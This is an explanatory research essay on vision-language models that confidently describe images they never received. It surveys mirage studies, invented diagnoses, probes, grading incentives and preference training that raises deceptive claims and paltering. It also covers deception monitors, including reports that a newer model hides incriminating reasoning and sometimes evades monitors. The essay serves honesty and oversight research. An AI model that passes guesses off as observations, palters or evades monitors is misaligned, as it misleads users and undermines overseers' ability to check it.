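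A bare "7" can be deceptive even though it doesn't describe the chart, because the user asked what the chart shows and will assume the number came from it. The strict format only removes the model's room to correct that assumption.

Deception in ordinary use fell by almost four-fifths (last row of the table), while the missing-image results got worse. Few ordinary requests are missing an image, so a model can improve on average and still fail badly when an image fails to upload.

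OpenAI's later system cards also test for deception in other ways. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in real conversations and estimated how often the new replies were deceptive. The section on deceiving users in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests, neither with images. The closer equivalent gives the model a task that requires a web search, but no search tool, and counts how often its final message fails to mention that the tool was missing. At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed about ten times as often as Astra. Anthropic uses a broader test of missing inputs. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts that lack context such as an attachment and another 500 that call for tools the model doesn't have.

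In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions about pictures that were not supplied, in 20 categories from medicine to geography. They counted a response as a "mirage" if it described visual details without any sign of doubt. On average, the models did this more than 60 per cent of the time. With extra instructions of the kind that benchmarks often add, most models did it 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

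Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a missing chest X-ray, brain scan, heart trace, pathology slide and photograph of skin, 200 times each. Overall, the model diagnosed a disease more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis. The diseases it invented included heart attacks and melanoma, which would need urgent attention.

### Whether the model knows that the picture is missing

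When a model confidently describes a picture the user never sent, the description is closer to an honest error if nothing inside the model registers that the picture is missing, even though it looks like a guess presented as an observation.

Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 benchmark questions without the pictures, then repeated them with a statement that the image was missing and an instruction to guess. Its accuracy fell in most categories. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, it did worse with the added text in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models have two modes, and that acting as if a picture exists gives them access to associations that deliberate guessing doesn't. They acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism, and the instruction to guess may simply have made GPT-5.1 try less hard.

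Researchers can examine open models more closely. Hong and Quan's experiments suggest that models usually register a black image, but a black image still produces visual tokens, while a missing image produces none. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether a model that has been given an image sometimes answers as if it hadn't.

They reworded each question four times and had the model answer every version with and without the image. If both answers were the same and used similar words, they labelled the answer given with the image mirage-like. If the model objected, when the image was missing, that it needed it, they labelled the answer given with the image genuine. They then looked for pairs of answers with different labels where only the wording of the question differed. A linear probe on the language model's activity told the two labels apart 72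 per cent of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B, where chance is 50. Probes that compared both members of a pair reached 92 and 77 per cent, but a monitor in a real conversation would have only one response.

The labels are a rough guide to whether a model looked at the picture. If it would guess "red" without the picture and also sees red in the picture, its two answers will match even though it looked. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore call the labels a proxy and leave causal tests to future work.

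The paired data can't support their further conclusion that some mirages exist in the model's visual representations and not in its text. Both questions in a pair come after the same image, and the models use ordinary causal attention, so the visual tokens are identical for both. Any difference the probe detects must be in the positions that hold the question or the answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues found no signal in the encoder or the projector, but that means little, at least for these pairs, because neither component receives the question.

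### Why guessing pays

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. If a model would be right with probability $p$, answering earns $p$ on average and declining earns 0, so it should always answer, however little it can see. A grader can change this by deducting $k$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is above zero only if

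$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

Suppose a lorry hides most of the traffic light and the model has a 55 per cent chance of being right if it answers "green". If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nothing, guessing earns 0.55 points on average. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing still earns 0.10. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing loses 0.80, and a model that maximizes its score will decline to answer unless it is at least 75 per cent sure.

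Models can score well on real benchmarks by guessing, even without the picture. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions (48 per cent) when Asadi and colleagues withheld the images. If a developer used such questions as a training reward and some images failed to load, a model would receive an average of 0.48 points per question for inventing answers and nothing for honestly refusing. Even if each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average −0.04 points, only slightly worse than refusing.

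This explains why a model answers, but not why it presents a guess as an observation. "I can't see the lamp, but it's probably green" contains the same guess and would earn the same point from a program that checks only the colour. Hiding the uncertainty earns a higher reward when the grader also rewards confidence. For example, a rater who never opens the photograph will find a plain "green" more helpful than a hedged one. OpenAI notes that reinforcement learning can teach models to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their internal reasoning is uncertain, because this earns a high reward when it succeeds. A related OpenAI study, as reported in Tom's Guide's *Study finds ChatGPT-5 is wrong about 1 in 4 times*, attributes the problem to benchmarks and leaderboards that reward confident answers.

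Earlier stages of training also leave models unprepared for a missing picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that ordinary training data never contain absent or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model what to do about one. The paper proposes that the model fills the gap with an average over the images $v$ that its training data make likely for the question $q$:

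$$p(a\mid q) = \sum_v p(a\mid q,v)\,\hat p(v\mid q)$$

If 70 per cent of the training photographs that fit "What colour is the light?" showed a red light, the model would favour "red" when no photograph was attached. This would also explain the bias towards disease, since images tend to enter a collection because they show something noteworthy. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix the problem, because when the question makes the answer easy to guess, a model that ignores the picture can do almost as well as one that uses it. In the ten subject areas the paper studies, having the image improved accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

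### Beliefs and claims before and after preference training

Liang and colleagues compared what language models believe with what they claim. The models took no images, but the researchers tested the same models before and after preference training, which studies of image descriptions have rarely done.

In their main experiment, the model helps a customer choose between three products. The customer wants a particular feature, such as 5G, but can see only the prices. The model also has a list of features, where the feature is marked as present in the cheapest product, marked as absent, or left out. Preference training had rewarded the model for the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

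| What the model had been told | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Guesses presented as observations (the middle row) and statements contrary to the evidence (the last row) both became far more common.

Liang and colleagues measured the model's beliefs separately from its claims by asking it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recording the probability it gave to "true". They found that training had changed the model's claims much more than its beliefs, and described the model as having become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

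They summarize the gap between the two as a Bullshit Index. If $p$ is the model's belief and $y$ is 1 when it claims the statement is true and 0 when it claims it is false, then

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between them. An index near 1 means that claims have little to do with beliefs. A model that systematically stated the opposite of what it believed would score near 0, because a liar's claims still depend on the truth. After preference training, the index rose by 0.285.

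Liang and colleagues interpret the rise in the index as growing indifference to truth, but a lower standard of evidence could also cause it. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims "true" whenever its belief is above 0.5. Its index is 0.13. If training lowers that cut-off to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48. The model now asserts things it rates as probably false, but its beliefs still determine every claim.

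In signal detection terms, a positive claim is a hit when the product has the feature and a false alarm when it doesn't. After training, Llama-3-8B's sensitivity $d'$ fell from 2.3 to 1.5, and its criterion $c$ moved from about 0 to −1.2. Its claims followed the facts less closely, but the larger change was a strong bias towards positive claims, so "indifferent" describes only part of the effect.

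#### How far this carries over to images

A researcher could easily apply the method to image descriptions by asking a neutral multiple-choice question about the lamp to measure what the model believes, then recording what it tells a user who hopes the lamp was green.

The result would be harder to interpret for images. The Llama models read the facts in a text table that stated them outright. With a photograph, training could also change how the model encodes the facts, making both its belief and its claim wrong. The Bullshit Index would stay low because the claim would still match the belief. Belief is also measured from the model's answer to a question, so training could distort the measurement directly. For images, researchers would need to check that measurement against a probe on the visual tokens and against the picture.

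The reward was also unusually crude. Customers rated their satisfaction before they could find out whether the product had the feature, whereas developers often combine preferences with accuracy checks. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding satisfaction alone can make a model's claims diverge from its beliefs, but it doesn't show how far commercial training has done so. Models also differ in how well they resist this kind of pressure. On MASK, a test of whether pressure can make a model assert what it believes to be false, *Honesty & Hallucinations* lists honesty rates of 89.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

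Paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, would escape any measure that checks claims one at a time. Liang and colleagues found that it became more common after preference training and that each instance did more harm to the customer's choice, with the average loss rising from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale. A model could palter about the junction by writing that "several cars are moving and the road ahead is clear" and leaving out the red light. Each claim would match its internal states. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, notes that a model can create a false belief by choosing which parts of an image to reveal or conceal, and that the field lacks standard benchmarks for deception in multimodal models. A test for paltering would have to compare what the model mentions with what it internally represents as important to the question.

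### Monitoring descriptions

The simplest monitor reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI used one on a large sample of conversations and flagged deception in about 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's. On a set of labelled conversations, 81 per cent of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84 per cent of the deceptive ones.

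The share of a monitor's warnings that are right depends on how common deception is. Suppose a monitor for image descriptions catches 84 per cent of dishonest ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. If 2 per cent of descriptions are dishonest, about 63 per cent of its warnings will be right. If 0.1 per cent are dishonest, about 8 per cent of its warnings will be right.

Written reasoning is also weaker evidence about pictures than about actions. A monitor can compare "I ran the tests" with a log of what the model ran. But Asadi and colleagues found that reasoning about absent images reads just like reasoning about real ones. If a model's reasoning and answer both describe a green lamp, the monitor has no mismatch to flag.

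Such monitors may find less evidence in the reasoning of newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. These findings come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade, and OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall. It still concludes that developers need to audit models by more than their written reasoning.

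Another kind of monitor translates a model's internal activity into text. In December 2025, Anthropic described Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. Such a tool might answer "What colour is the lit lamp?" from an image's visual tokens alone.

The translator is also a language model, so it could guess that the lamp is red because most lamps in its training data were, or pick up "green" from the user's remark. Researchers could test for both by changing the lamp's colour while keeping the conversation the same, then changing the remark while keeping the lamp the same. A trustworthy translation should change only in the first test.

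Even a reliable monitor could do harm if developers used it as a reward. Suppose they penalize a model whenever its description differs from what the monitor reads, but raters still prefer agreement. Training can satisfy both by making the model encode the red lamp as green. The monitor could then no longer catch the error, because a reporting failure would have become an encoding failure. Freezing the encoder would only partly prevent this. It is safer to keep the monitor out of the reward and check a sample of descriptions against the photographs.
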